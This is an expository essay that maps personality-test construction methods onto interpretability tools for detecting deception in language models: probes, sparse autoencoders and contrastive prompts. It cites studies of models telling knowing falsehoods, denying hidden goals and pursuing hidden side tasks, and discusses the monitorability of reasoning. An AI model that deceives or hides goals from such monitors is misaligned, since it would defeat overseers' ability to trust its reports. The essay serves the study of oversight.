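# Finding features inside AI systems: unsupervised discovery or keying to behaviour, judged by the history of personality tests

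## The same choice in personality testing and in AI interpretability

Interpretability is the study of which quantities a trained AI model computes between its input and its output, and what those quantities represent. One practical aim is to detect a property of the model's state, such as whether it is lying, without relying on the text it produces. Psychologists who built personality tests similarly wanted to measure things they could not observe directly, such as anxiety or suitability for an occupation. From the 1920s on, they developed several ways to do this using a person's answers to a list of questions. Interpretability researchers now use closely related methods.

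### A score for deception

Suppose a company runs a language model as a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for hours with little supervision. After each step, the company wants a score for whether the model is deceiving its user. It could base this score on the model's writing, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of research plans from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) expects this writing to become less reliable evidence as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

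The team must first decide what counts as deception. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) covers only knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. This definition excludes misleading statements that the model believes to be true, and it ignores intent. A knowing falsehood can even be true, if the model has its facts wrong. Establishing what a model believes is hard. Sometimes the conversation contains the evidence, as when a tool has just returned a result and the model reports the opposite. Sometimes researchers can remove a source of pressure from the prompt, change nothing else, and see the model reverse its answer. In other cases they know that the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training set of 163,016 transcripts mainly on evidence inside the conversation,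 because such labels hold for any competent model.

The team then computes the score from the model's activations. A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, the activations. These carry a great deal of information about the computation, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the raw numbers are opaque to a human reader. A direction is a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives a total that measures how far the activations lie along that direction. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the activations represent, usually as a direction.

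A linear probe is a direction fitted to labelled examples. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the standard form, logistic regression, for deception:

P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the examples labelled deceptive get high probabilities and the honest ones get low probabilities. A cruder method involves no fitting. The researcher subtracts the average activations over the honest examples from the average over the deceptive ones and uses the result as w.

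Probes can work very well. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of tests in which an agent pursues a hidden side task, the best probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues reached 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Those probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes but also learn from labelled examples.

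Researchers can build a dictionary of features without labels. They collect activations from large amounts of text and train a second network, most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions in a large learned set, the dictionary. They then search the dictionary for a direction that appears to concern deception. Researchers took this approach because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons (single units of the network), so they had to untangle the concepts first. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for this and that most neurons are understandable as they stand. Dictionaries are no longer the only unsupervised tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from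 the description.

### Items, scales and criteria

In personality testing, an item is a single question or statement, such as "I laugh a lot", which the respondent accepts, rejects or rates on a range of answers. A scale is a set of items whose answers the tester adds up, with or without weights, into one score. Testers combine items because single items are weak measures. Even good items rarely correlate above 0.3 with one another, according to *Measurement*, a handbook chapter on building scales (Revelle and Garner, 2022). A criterion is the outside fact that the score should predict, such as a diagnosis, an occupation or a rating by people who know the respondent.

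Burisch (1978), in *Construction strategies for multiscale personality inventories*, distinguished external, inductive and deductive strategies for choosing which items go into a scale. The textbook chapter *Objective Personality Testing* describes the three strategies under the same names.

Under the external strategy, also called criterion keying, the tester gives a large and varied pool of items to people whose standing on the criterion is already known. The tester keeps the items that the groups answer differently, whatever their apparent content. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire for psychiatric assessment, was first built this way. The tester needs no theory of the disorder, but a poor criterion or an unrepresentative group produces a poor scale. Fitting a linear probe to labelled behaviour is the same procedure, with activations in place of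 answers.

In the inductive strategy, the tester groups items by how they correlate with one another, without using a criterion. The usual method is factor analysis, which explains the correlations by a few unobserved variables. Each group forms a scale, which the tester names afterwards from the items' content. Dictionary learning likewise finds the directions first, and a person or another model labels them later.

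Under the deductive strategy, the tester defines the property and then writes items that, according to the theory, should reveal it. This is quick and usually produces short scales that make sense to the people who use them, but a scale based on a wrong theory will also be wrong.

Researchers can't write an activation the way a tester writes an item, so the theory has to go into the prompts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) instruct Google's Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one case, and a deceptive person in the other. In both cases they supply the same factual sentence as the model's reply, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They take the layer 20 activations over the reply, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot pick up whether the sentence turned out true.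 They then average these activations and fit a logistic regression to tell the two instructions apart.

Natarajan and colleagues also varied the theory, using a language model to draft 23 pairs of instructions based on a published taxonomy of deception. Of these, 16 covered types such as the bluff, the white lie and concealment, and 7 were controls. Across 2,000 probes, which also included differently framed instructions, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of factual sentences for 2.5%. On one test set, in which models under pressure deny facts they know, the generic pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, and a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. The second figure is biased upward because the researchers picked the best pair after seeing the results. Still, the pattern fits the deductive strategy, in which a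 measure depends heavily on how well its author has understood the property.

This method is a hybrid. It uses labels and the same arithmetic as an ordinary probe. But each label records which instruction the researcher wrote, not anything the model did without being instructed to, so the content of the measure comes from the theory.

The psychometricians Revelle and Garner have drawn the parallel with machine learning themselves, calling factor analysis unsupervised learning and the choice of items by their correlation with a criterion supervised learning. Psychometricians use the older terms less consistently. Oosterveld, Vorst and Smits (2019), in *Methods for questionnaire design*, class criterion keying as "inductive", along with factor analysis, because both rely on data rather than on theory or judgement. Burisch uses "inductive" for scales built without a criterion, which fits the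 AI case better.

| Personality testing | Language models |
|---|---|
| One person's answers | The activations at one moment, on one input |
| Item | One number in the list of activations |
| Scale | A weighted sum of activations, that is, a direction |
| Criterion, such as a diagnosis | A label, such as "knowing falsehood" |
| External strategy: keep the items that predict the criterion | A probe fitted to labelled behaviour |
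| Inductive strategy: factor analysis of the items | A dictionary learned without labels |
| Deductive strategy: write items from a theory | A direction from contrasting prompts written from a theory |

The strategies can give quite different scales from the same answers. Revelle and Garner take six activities from a questionnaire on gender roles. Sewing on buttons, making beds and ironing correlate with one another at about 0.6, and doing repairs, changing fuses and shovelling snow correlate with one another at 0.5 to 0.7. Correlations between items in different groups are close to zero. Factor analysis therefore yields two scales, roughly housework and repairs. But all six items also correlate with the respondent's gender, with absolute values between 0.49 and 0.67, so a tester who keys to gender will combine them into one scale, scoring one group negatively. That scale predicts gender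 well but doesn't correspond to any single dimension in the answers.

Something similar seems to happen inside models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect deception, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They found 20 directions that encoded deception in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in larger models. So there may be no single deception feature for a team to find when it searches a dictionary.

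### Where the correspondence is loose

The biggest difference is that a personality tester usually gives the same items once to many people, while an interpretability researcher usually records one model at many moments. The correlations between items in a personality test therefore reflect differences among people. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called this ordinary kind of factor analysis R-technique. He used the name P-technique for the second arrangement, in which one person's scores are factor-analysed over a series of occasions.

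A pattern across people need not hold within each person. People who worry a lot may also sleep badly, even if none of them sleeps worse in the weeks they worry more. A probe fitted to one model separates that model's deceptive moments from its honest ones, but it does not rank models by honesty the way a personality scale ranks people. Nearly all the evidence on how to build personality tests is about ranking people, so it applies to these probes only by analogy.

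P-technique can supply little evidence to fill the gap, because clinicians hardly used it. Cattell and Birkett (1980), in *Can P-Technique Diagnosis Be Practicably Shortened?*, blamed this partly on the time it takes. Their case was one alcoholic tested on 100 occasions, and they asked whether 50 would have been enough. A model can be tested on many occasions in almost no time, but many of those occasions are only partly independent, because neighbouring tokens in one transcript share most of their context.

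Some AI experiments come closer to comparing two people. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that other researchers had trained and had both deny the same hidden goal in the same words, though only one was lying. Their probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

Another difference is that people choose their answers to a personality test, while a model does not select its activations as a reply to the researcher. People can misread an item, answer carelessly or lie, and Revelle and Garner count dishonest answers as a recurring problem of unknown size. *Objective Personality Testing* discusses an MMPI item about rarely noticing one's heart pounding. The answer may depend on illness, but also on how many stairs the person has just climbed or whether the result affects a disability payment. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid relying on a chosen answer in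 their monitoring tests. After each step they insert a question, such as whether the model did anything the user had not asked for, and supply the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn. The score is the difference between the probe's readings for the two answers. Training can still change a model's activations, so this method does not guarantee that the reading stays reliable.

Items also have wording, which a tester can read before collecting any data. A single activation has none, so the table's match between an item and one number is weak, though perhaps less weak than researchers used to think. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they chose neurons by their apparent meaning, judged from what activates them and what they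 add to the output, which is rather like choosing items by their wording. They then used the neurons to detect harmful text with no further training. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually fell short of classifiers trained on labels.

Finally, researchers can change a model's activations. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to test what they contribute, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes methods that strengthen a concept such as honesty inside a model. A personality tester cannot set a respondent's answer to item 40 from inside and watch what the person then does. Evidence about what personality scales measure has come largely from correlations, and interpretability researchers can add experiments.

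### What any such measure has to answer

Oosterveld and colleagues classify construction methods by the quality each one optimises. This is prediction for criterion keying, correlation among the items for factor analysis, and accurate representation of the concept for theory-led methods. Oosterveld and colleagues warn that a scale built to be best on one of these qualities will probably not be best on the others. So however the team built its deception score, it needs to check the score for all three.

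According to Revelle and Garner, for roughly the first fifty years of modern testing, psychologists used "validity" to mean only that a score predicted the criterion in cases not used to build the score.

A score can predict an outcome while measuring something other than what it was meant to measure. Natarajan and colleagues describe earlier probes that flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive, which suggests that the probes responded to invention in general.

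A probe that works well on familiar kinds of cases may do worse on new ones. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a test set and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The probe built from the generic pair of instructions, which wasn't trained on any of the ten, averaged 0.689.

A job applicant has a reason to look well-adjusted on a personality test, and a claimant for disability payments has a reason to look ill. According to *Objective Personality Testing*, criterion keying gives some protection against such faking because it can select items whose link to the criterion neither the tester nor the respondent would have guessed. The chapter adds that some of those items may have been selected by chance.

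## Building a measure keyed to a behaviour

Most early personality testers wrote questions that seemed to bear on a trait, then judged which answer should count towards it. Their judgements were often wrong. *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, a textbook chapter, describes how Landis and Katz in 1934 checked one such questionnaire, the Bernreuter Personality Inventory, against the answers of psychiatric patients. They found that 69% of the normal sample said they were critical of others, compared with only 32% of the neurotic patients. Humm and Wadsworth tried out their own questions on groups with and without each temperament, and found that only about a quarter of the questions worked as they had expected. Criterion keying replaces such guesses with data on how people answer.

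### From item pool to scale

Edward Strong published his Vocational Interest Blank in 1927. It listed activities and occupations, and the respondent marked each as something he would like, dislike or feel indifferent to. Strong, in *Procedure for Scoring an Interest Test*, a paper he read to vocational counsellors in 1930, worked through the first of its 420 items, "actor (not movie)". Of 575 engineers, 9% said they would like the work. So did 25% of a comparison group of 3,920 "men in general", which pooled men from 27 occupations with college seniors. Strong turned this gap into a scoring weight:

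φ = (p₁ − p₂) / √((p₁ + p₂)(2 − p₁ − p₂))

weight = 10φ / ((1 − φ²)s)

Here p₁ is the proportion of engineers who gave the answer, p₂ is the proportion of men in general who gave it, and s is the standard deviation of the answer when both groups count equally. For liking "actor", φ is −0.213 and s is 0.375, so the weight is −6. Disliking it has a weight of +4, because engineers were more likely than men in general to dislike it. A man's engineering score is the sum of his weights over all the items. The counsellor then rescored the same sheet for law, architecture and other occupations, using a different set of weights for each. Zickar and Min explain in *A history of vocational interest measurement* that, for women, the comparison was with women in general.

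Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley used the same logic for the MMPI, whose first scales they published in 1940. They collected more than 1,000 items from psychiatric textbooks, older questionnaires and clinical experience, and cut them to 504 true-or-false statements. They began with hypochondriasis, which they defined as an abnormal neurotic concern over bodily health. It was a fairly distinct diagnosis, and they had plenty of patients with it.

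Hathaway and McKinley's criterion group was 50 uncomplicated cases. Their main control group was 724 friends and relatives of patients at the University Hospitals in Minneapolis, none of them under a doctor's care. To rule out other explanations for a difference between these two groups, they added four more: 265 high-school graduates seeking advice before college, 265 skilled workers, 254 patients with physical diseases and 221 psychiatric patients with any diagnosis.

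For each item they compared the proportions answering "true", and kept the item for further checks if the difference was at least twice its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(pq(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, p is the proportion answering "true" in both groups together, and q is 1 − p. The textbook chapter illustrates the rule with a statement close to a real item, "I am in good health most of the time". Of the 262 normal respondents, 81% agree, compared with 34% of the 50 patients, which gives a z of nearly 7. A statement about frequent headaches fails the test, with 4% agreement in one group and 10% in the other.

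The procedure was not purely empirical, despite its reputation. Hathaway and McKinley also dropped items that seemed to reflect marital status or social class, and a few whose content they judged unrelated to hypochondriasis. The remaining 55 items were each worth one point.

Many patients in the psychiatric control group scored high on this first version although the staff had seen no hypochondriasis in them, a fault that only this group could reveal. So Hathaway and McKinley took the 50 highest scorers without hypochondriacal symptoms, compared them with the original 50 patients, and found the items that separated the two groups. They then subtracted a point for each of these items that a respondent answered in the non-hypochondriacal direction. In cross-validation, a trial on cases not used to build the scale, the corrected score separated the groups better than the uncorrected one. Later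 revisions removed most of the correction items and some of the original ones, leaving 33 items.

The two projects reached different conclusions about weights. Hathaway and McKinley tried several weighting schemes and found no advantage over counting one point per item. When Strong reduced his weights, which ran from −30 to +30, to −1, 0 and +1, the share of men who received an A rating for an occupation other than their own rose from 7.7% to 25.2%. This happened even though the simpler scores correlated at 0.93 with the originals and were slightly more reliable. Sample size may explain part of the difference between the projects. Strong had found 100 men per occupation too few and moved to at least 250, whereas a weight estimated from 50 patients is quite noisy. His result also suggests that high correlation or better reliability is not a good enough reason to replace one version of a score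 with another.

### An answer as a piece of behaviour

A tester who selects items this way does not have to believe the answers. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who worked on the MMPI, made this argument in 1945. Testers had treated an answer as a self-rating, which is useful only if respondents observe themselves accurately and read the question as the tester meant it. Meehl proposed treating the answer as verbal behaviour that is interesting in itself, and the tester has to discover what it correlates with.

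Meehl gave the example of the item "My parents and family find more fault with me than they should". To treat the answer as a report of fact, a tester would need to know how much fault the parents find, how much they should find, and what the respondent means by finding fault. Meehl thought these questions unprofitable. The item was useful because patients with psychopathic personalities agreed with it more often than people in general did. He suspected that the accurate answer for many of them was "false", because their parents had many good reasons to find fault with them.

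It is harder to explain why depressed patients denied the item "I sometimes tease animals" more often than other people did. One can think of a reason afterwards, but hardly anyone would have written the item for a depression scale. *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF* gives a similar case, in which schizophrenic patients were less likely than normal respondents to say that they sometimes cross the street to avoid meeting people. The answer helps with the diagnosis even if it is untrue.

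If a high score on a keyed scale means only that someone answers as the hypochondriacal patients did, the tester can't conclude that the person is hypochondriacal. Clinicians therefore came to call the MMPI scales by number, since a name like "Scale 1" doesn't suggest a diagnosis. Barrett (2009) argues in *Understanding the mind* that items can likewise separate schizophrenia patients from other people without measuring the illness.

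Testers could choose whether to take Meehl's attitude to a questionnaire, because they could still read the items and form a view about them. Researchers working with activations usually have no alternative. A single number at layer 20 is not a statement that could be true or false, and a researcher can learn what it correlates with only by recording it in many situations.

### Fitting a linear probe

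A team building a deception probe follows the same steps, but its pool already exists, because a large model computes thousands of numbers at each of several dozen layers for every token. The team still has to collect the criterion and control groups, which are prompts and transcripts labelled deceptive or honest.

Hathaway and McKinley's problem with the psychiatric patients also applies to probes. If the honest examples are all calm answers to factual questions and the deceptive ones all come from tense negotiations, the probe can separate them by tension rather than deception, so the team also needs examples of honest negotiations. If the first probe gives high deception scores to some honest transcripts, the team can add more transcripts of that kind and fit the probe again, which machine-learning engineers call hard negative mining.

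The team must also decide where in the model to read activations. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied this for ordinary concepts such as objects and emotions. They scored each token by the dot product of its activations with a concept's direction, which is the weighted sum that a linear probe computes. They then measured the share of a concept's labelled tokens that scored above 98% of the tokens from inputs without the concept. On a set of labelled photographs, this share rose with depth and levelled off in the middle layers. It averaged only about 40% there, so most tokens that belonged to a concept scored much like tokens that did not.

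The choice of token matters at least as much. A common practice is to read the last token or average over all of them. Goldberg and colleagues compared both methods with a rule that uses only the few highest-scoring tokens. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect detector scores 1. For emotions in text, F1 was 0.21 for the last token, 0.28 for the average and 0.45 for the highest-scoring tokens. For objects in one set of photographs, the figures were 0.36, 0.67 and 0.83. Deception may be spread over a text differently from emotions or objects, so a team would have to repeat the comparison on its own examples.

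With a layer and a token rule chosen, the team can compute a direction. The difference of means is

w = m_D − m_H

where m_D and m_H are the average activations over the deceptive and the honest examples. Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and constant b that make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 if example i is labelled "deceptive" and 0 if it is labelled "honest", and pᵢ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the example is deceptive. The sum grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights, with a strength λ that the team sets.

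The two methods treat overlapping information differently. The difference of means, like Strong's formula, looks at each item alone. If 50 activations all rise together when the topic is money, and lies in the examples happen to be slightly more often about money, all 50 receive weight. Regression takes the overlap into account. The formula that Revelle and Garner give for ordinary multiple regression shows how:

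β = R⁻¹r

Here r lists each item's correlation with the criterion, R holds the items' correlations with one another, and β is the list of weights. When the items are uncorrelated, each item's weight is its correlation with the criterion. When they overlap, R⁻¹ adjusts the weights so that shared information isn't counted twice. It can also give weight to an item that doesn't predict the criterion by itself but cancels an irrelevant influence on another item. However, using R requires the team to estimate many more quantities from the same examples.

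The team then tests the probe on examples it has not used. It should keep each conversation whole when it divides the data, because tokens from the same conversation resemble each other and a probe fitted on some of them can score better on the rest. It also needs three sets of examples: one to fit the weights, a second to choose the layer, token rule and λ, and a third to measure the final accuracy. Choosing the best of 40 layers on the third set would be another round of item selection, and the chosen layer could again score well partly by luck.

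Finally, someone must decide which score calls for action. During the First World War, Woodworth and Poffenberger wrote 116 questions to screen American recruits for mental instability. Normal men gave about 10 answers that suggested a problem, and the plan was to have a psychiatrist interview anyone who gave 20 or more. A probe's threshold can likewise select steps for a closer look. Suppose 1 step in 1,000 is deceptive, and the threshold flags 90% of deceptive steps and 2% of honest ones. Over 100,000 steps, it flags 90 deceptive steps and 1,998 honest ones, so about 1 flag in 23 is correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much effort each check takes.

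### Which signals to combine

A score that adds up several items can predict much better than any one of them. How much better depends on how far the items repeat each other. For items on a common scale and with equal weights, Revelle and Garner give the correlation between the total and the criterion as

r = k·r_y / √(k + k(k − 1)·r_x)

where k is the number of items, r_y their average correlation with the criterion, and r_x their average correlation with one another. The top of the fraction is what the items jointly share with the criterion, which grows in step with k. The bottom is the standard deviation of the total. It grows faster when the items rise and fall together.

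If ten items each correlate with the criterion at 0.3 and with one another at 0.1, their total correlates with the criterion at 3/√19, or 0.69. If they instead correlate with one another at 0.4, the total correlates with the criterion at only 3/√46, or 0.44. Adding more items would hardly help in the second case, because the total's correlation approaches a limit of r_y/√r_x, where r_y is each item's correlation with the criterion and r_x is the items' correlation with one another. That limit is 0.47 in the second case and 0.95 in the first.

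The six household activities from the gender-role questionnaire show the same effect. Putting Revelle and Garner's correlations into the formula for predicting gender gives about 0.70 for the three housework items and 0.69 for the three repair items. All six together, with one group scored negatively, give 0.93. The two groups of items are nearly unrelated, so each adds information the other lacks.

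For a probe, ten readings from neighbouring tokens or adjacent layers may be little more useful than one, since they largely repeat each other. A reading that is wrong in different cases adds more, even if it is less accurate alone. For example, the team might add the output of a monitor that uses only the model's actions.

Equal weighting works less well when many of the signals are noise. If the tester adds 40 items of pure noise to the ten good ones above, with r_x at 0.1, the correlation of the total falls from 0.69 to 3/√59, or 0.39. Averaging over a whole transcript can weaken a measure in the same way when most of the tokens have nothing to do with the property. This may partly explain why Goldberg and colleagues did better with a few high-scoring tokens, and why their accuracy fell when they included tokens beyond the top 5 to 10% of those belonging to the concept.

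Items that correlate strongly with one another make a scale easier to interpret, because they plainly have something in common. But the formula shows that these correlations also make the scale a worse predictor when r_y is held fixed.

### Items that fit by chance

Keying selects whatever separates the groups in the sample, including chance differences. Suppose a tester tries 500 items with no real relation to the criterion on 100 people. Chance correlations will typically be about 0.1 in size. About 23 items will pass Hathaway and McKinley's rule of twice the standard error. If the tester scores each in the direction it appears to point, these items will have an average correlation of about 0.24 with the criterion and about 0.06 with one another in this sample. The composite formula then gives the scale a correlation of 0.76 with the criterion, though its true correlation is zero.

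Edward Cureton gave this warning in 1950 in his article *Validity, reliability, and baloney*. As Revelle and Garner restate it, correlations fluctuate from sample to sample, so the best items in one sample will not necessarily be the best in the next. Hathaway and McKinley's five comparison groups gave only partial protection, because they compared the same 50 patients with every group, and an item that reflected an oddity of those 50 could pass all five tests.

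*Objective Personality Testing* lists the conditions under which shrinkage is most likely: a small or unrepresentative sample, and many variables to choose from. Probes often meet the second condition. A linear probe with 4,000 weights can, barring coincidences in the data, perfectly separate any 4,000 examples, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the examples used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the probe works. A useful control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Accuracy on held-out examples should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, information is leaking between the fitting and held-out sets.

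Revelle and Garner measured the problem using a survey of 50 gender-related attributes, such as gossiping and writing a computer program, with the respondent's gender as the criterion. They drew 100 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original, by picking people at random with replacement. Each sample therefore contained about 63% of the people, leaving the rest for testing.

| Predictors of gender | Correlation in the sample used for fitting | Correlation in the people left out |
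|---|---|---|
| All 50 items, each with its own weight | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| All 50 items added into one scale | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| All 50 items added into six scales, which are then weighted | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| The 10 items that correlate most with gender | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The regression with 50 separate weights looked best at first but lost the most. The ten keyed items showed no loss at this precision and matched a model that used all 50 items in six groups. Their average correlation with gender is 0.38, and the internal consistency that Revelle and Garner report implies an average correlation among the items of about 0.22. From these two values, the composite formula gives 0.69, which agrees with the result for the ten items.

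Keeping ten activations may not suit every probe, because each survey item was a fairly strong predictor by itself and a single activation may not be. The λ penalty instead keeps all the weights but shrinks them, and held-out examples can show which approach suits a particular model. When there are too few examples to set some aside permanently, the team can use ten-fold cross-validation, in which it fits the probe on nine tenths of the data, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats until every tenth has served as the test set.

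### Errors in the criterion

All of these steps rely on the labels being correct. Psychiatrists' diagnoses determined who entered the hypochondriasis group, so any consistent mistake in those diagnoses carried over into the scale. Strong chose his occupations partly because it was easy to establish who belonged to them. But a counsellor wants to know whether a young man would be content as an engineer, and being an engineer is only a proxy for that. Strong followed up Stanford students two years after they took the test. Among those who were sure they had settled on their life's work, 50% were in the occupation on which they had scored highest, and 12% had entered one that, according to their scores, would not interest them.

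A criterion can also rest on an assumption that later looks wrong. Hathaway and McKinley built the MMPI's Masculinity-Femininity scale partly by comparing homosexual men with 54 male soldiers. This put an idea of their time about homosexuality into a scale with a much broader name. Cross-validating the scale against the same groups would not have exposed that assumption.

Random labelling errors do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose a team has equal numbers of transcripts labelled deceptive and honest, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong for reasons unrelated to the activations. Each group's average then includes a tenth from the other group, so the difference of means shrinks to 0.8 of its true length but on average keeps its direction. The team needs more examples to find that direction reliably. It will also underestimate the probe's accuracy if the test labels have the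 same error rate, because even a perfect probe would agree with only 90% of them.

Consistent labelling errors change the direction itself. Suppose the labels come from another language model, and this judge tends to mark hesitant answers as lies and miss confident lies. The difference of means will then point partly towards hesitancy. If the same judge labels the held-out transcripts, the probe's measured accuracy rises when it reproduces the judge's mistakes, and training on more of the judge's labels will only make it reproduce them more closely. To find the error, the team needs some transcripts labelled from another source, such as ones where the model's report contradicts the tool output it received.

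## Building a set of features without a criterion

Factor analysis and dictionary learning use no labels, so a biased judge or a mistaken diagnosis cannot distort the directions they find. But researchers then have to make choices that a criterion would have settled. Psychologists argued about these choices for much of the twentieth century, and interpretability researchers now face similar ones.

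### The factor model

A factor analysis starts from R, the table of correlations between every pair of items. Revelle and Garner write the model as

R ≈ FF′ + U²

F has one row per item and one column per factor. Its entries are the loadings, which are the correlations between items and factors when the factors are uncorrelated. The correlation that the model implies between two items is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. FF′ contains these sums for every pair of items. U² holds the share of each item's variance that the factors don't explain. A program searches for the F and U² that best reproduce the observed correlations.

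Suppose that "I worry about things" and "I panic easily" correlate at 0.64, that "I like going out" and "I laugh a lot" also correlate at 0.64, and that items from different pairs do not correlate at all. Two factors reproduce these invented figures exactly, but they can do so in more than one way:

| Item | First solution: factor 1 | First solution: factor 2 | Second solution: factor 1 | Second solution: factor 2 |
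|---|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about things | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| I panic easily | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| I like going out | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| I laugh a lot | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

For worrying and panicking, the first solution gives 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the second gives 0.32 + 0.32, also 0.64. For worrying and going out, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.32 − 0.32. The unexplained share is 0.36 for every item in both. The second solution is simply the first turned by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work too. Turning the factors multiplies F by a matrix T for which TT′ is the identity matrix, so

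(FT)(FT)′ = FTT′F′ = FF′

Testing more people would not help to choose between the two solutions, because both imply the same correlations even though they describe people differently. The first has one factor for anxiety and another for sociability. The second has one for strong feelings of any kind and another for being carefree rather than anxious.

The analyst therefore has to choose a rotation. The usual rule is simple structure, which means each item loads highly on one factor and close to zero on the others. Varimax, a popular method, turns the factors until the squared loadings within each column differ as much as possible. These are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0 in the first solution and all 0.32 in the second, so varimax picks the first. Real data can be almost as tidy. When Revelle and Garner analysed ten household activities, every item loaded at 0.61 or more on its own factor and at 0.15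 or less on the other. They still consider finding the best rotation an unsolved problem. Analysts prefer simple structure because it makes factors easier to read, but it isn't evidence about causes.

Researchers must also choose the number of factors, since adding a factor never makes the fit worse. Revelle and Garner report no agreed way to do this. Several commercial programs by default keep every factor that accounts for more variance than a single item would, which Revelle and Garner call probably the worst rule. Parallel analysis instead keeps only factors that account for more variance than the corresponding factors in random data of the same size.

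Nor does anything in the arithmetic check the name that the analyst finally gives each factor.

### Sixteen factors, three or five

In the 1940s Cattell set out to map all of personality. He began with a list of nearly 18,000 words that Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert had collected from a dictionary. He grouped words of similar meaning until he had 35 clusters, then had people rate their acquaintances on them. Factor analysis of the ratings gave him about a dozen factors. He added four that he had found only in questionnaires, and in 1949 he published the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire, or 16PF. Cattell kept many narrow factors and let them correlate. He gave them letters and made-up names such as "parmia", because familiar words might bring the wrong associations.

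Hans Eysenck preferred a few broad factors. He extracted neuroticism and extraversion from data on soldiers in a wartime hospital, and his 1975 questionnaire added psychoticism. Other psychologists used Cattell's rating variables and found fewer factors than he had. Donald Fiske reported five in 1949, and in 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five again in eight samples. These became the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

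The three numbers conflict less than they seem to. Correlated factors can themselves be factor-analysed, which reduces Cattell's sixteen to a handful of broader ones, some of them close to Eysenck's. Revelle and Garner describe a set of 135 items that forms both 27 narrow scales and five broad ones. How many factors to use depends partly on how much detail the user wants.

Correlations may not settle which rotation of the factors to use. Jeffrey Gray accepted that Eysenck's extraversion and neuroticism spanned the right space, but he argued for rotating them to give anxiety and impulsivity, which he thought matched separate systems in the brain. The correlations fitted both versions equally well, so researchers needed other evidence, such as the effects of drugs, to choose between them.

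### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

The factor model has a direct relative in machine learning. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, describes it as a linear autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. An SAE instead expands its input into many numbers and forces most of them to be zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

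z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·S(z)

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the activations h by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero and keeps the rest positive. The result, z, has one entry for each direction in the dictionary. The second line, the decoder, computes the rebuilt activations ĥ by multiplying each active direction by its entry in z and adding the results. Each direction is a column of W_dec. The loss is the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty S(z), which is often the sum of the entries in z and is weighted by a strength α that the researcher sets. The widely used TopK version needs no penalty, because it keeps only the k largest entries. For example, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 directions on lists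 of 768 activations, with k set to 40.

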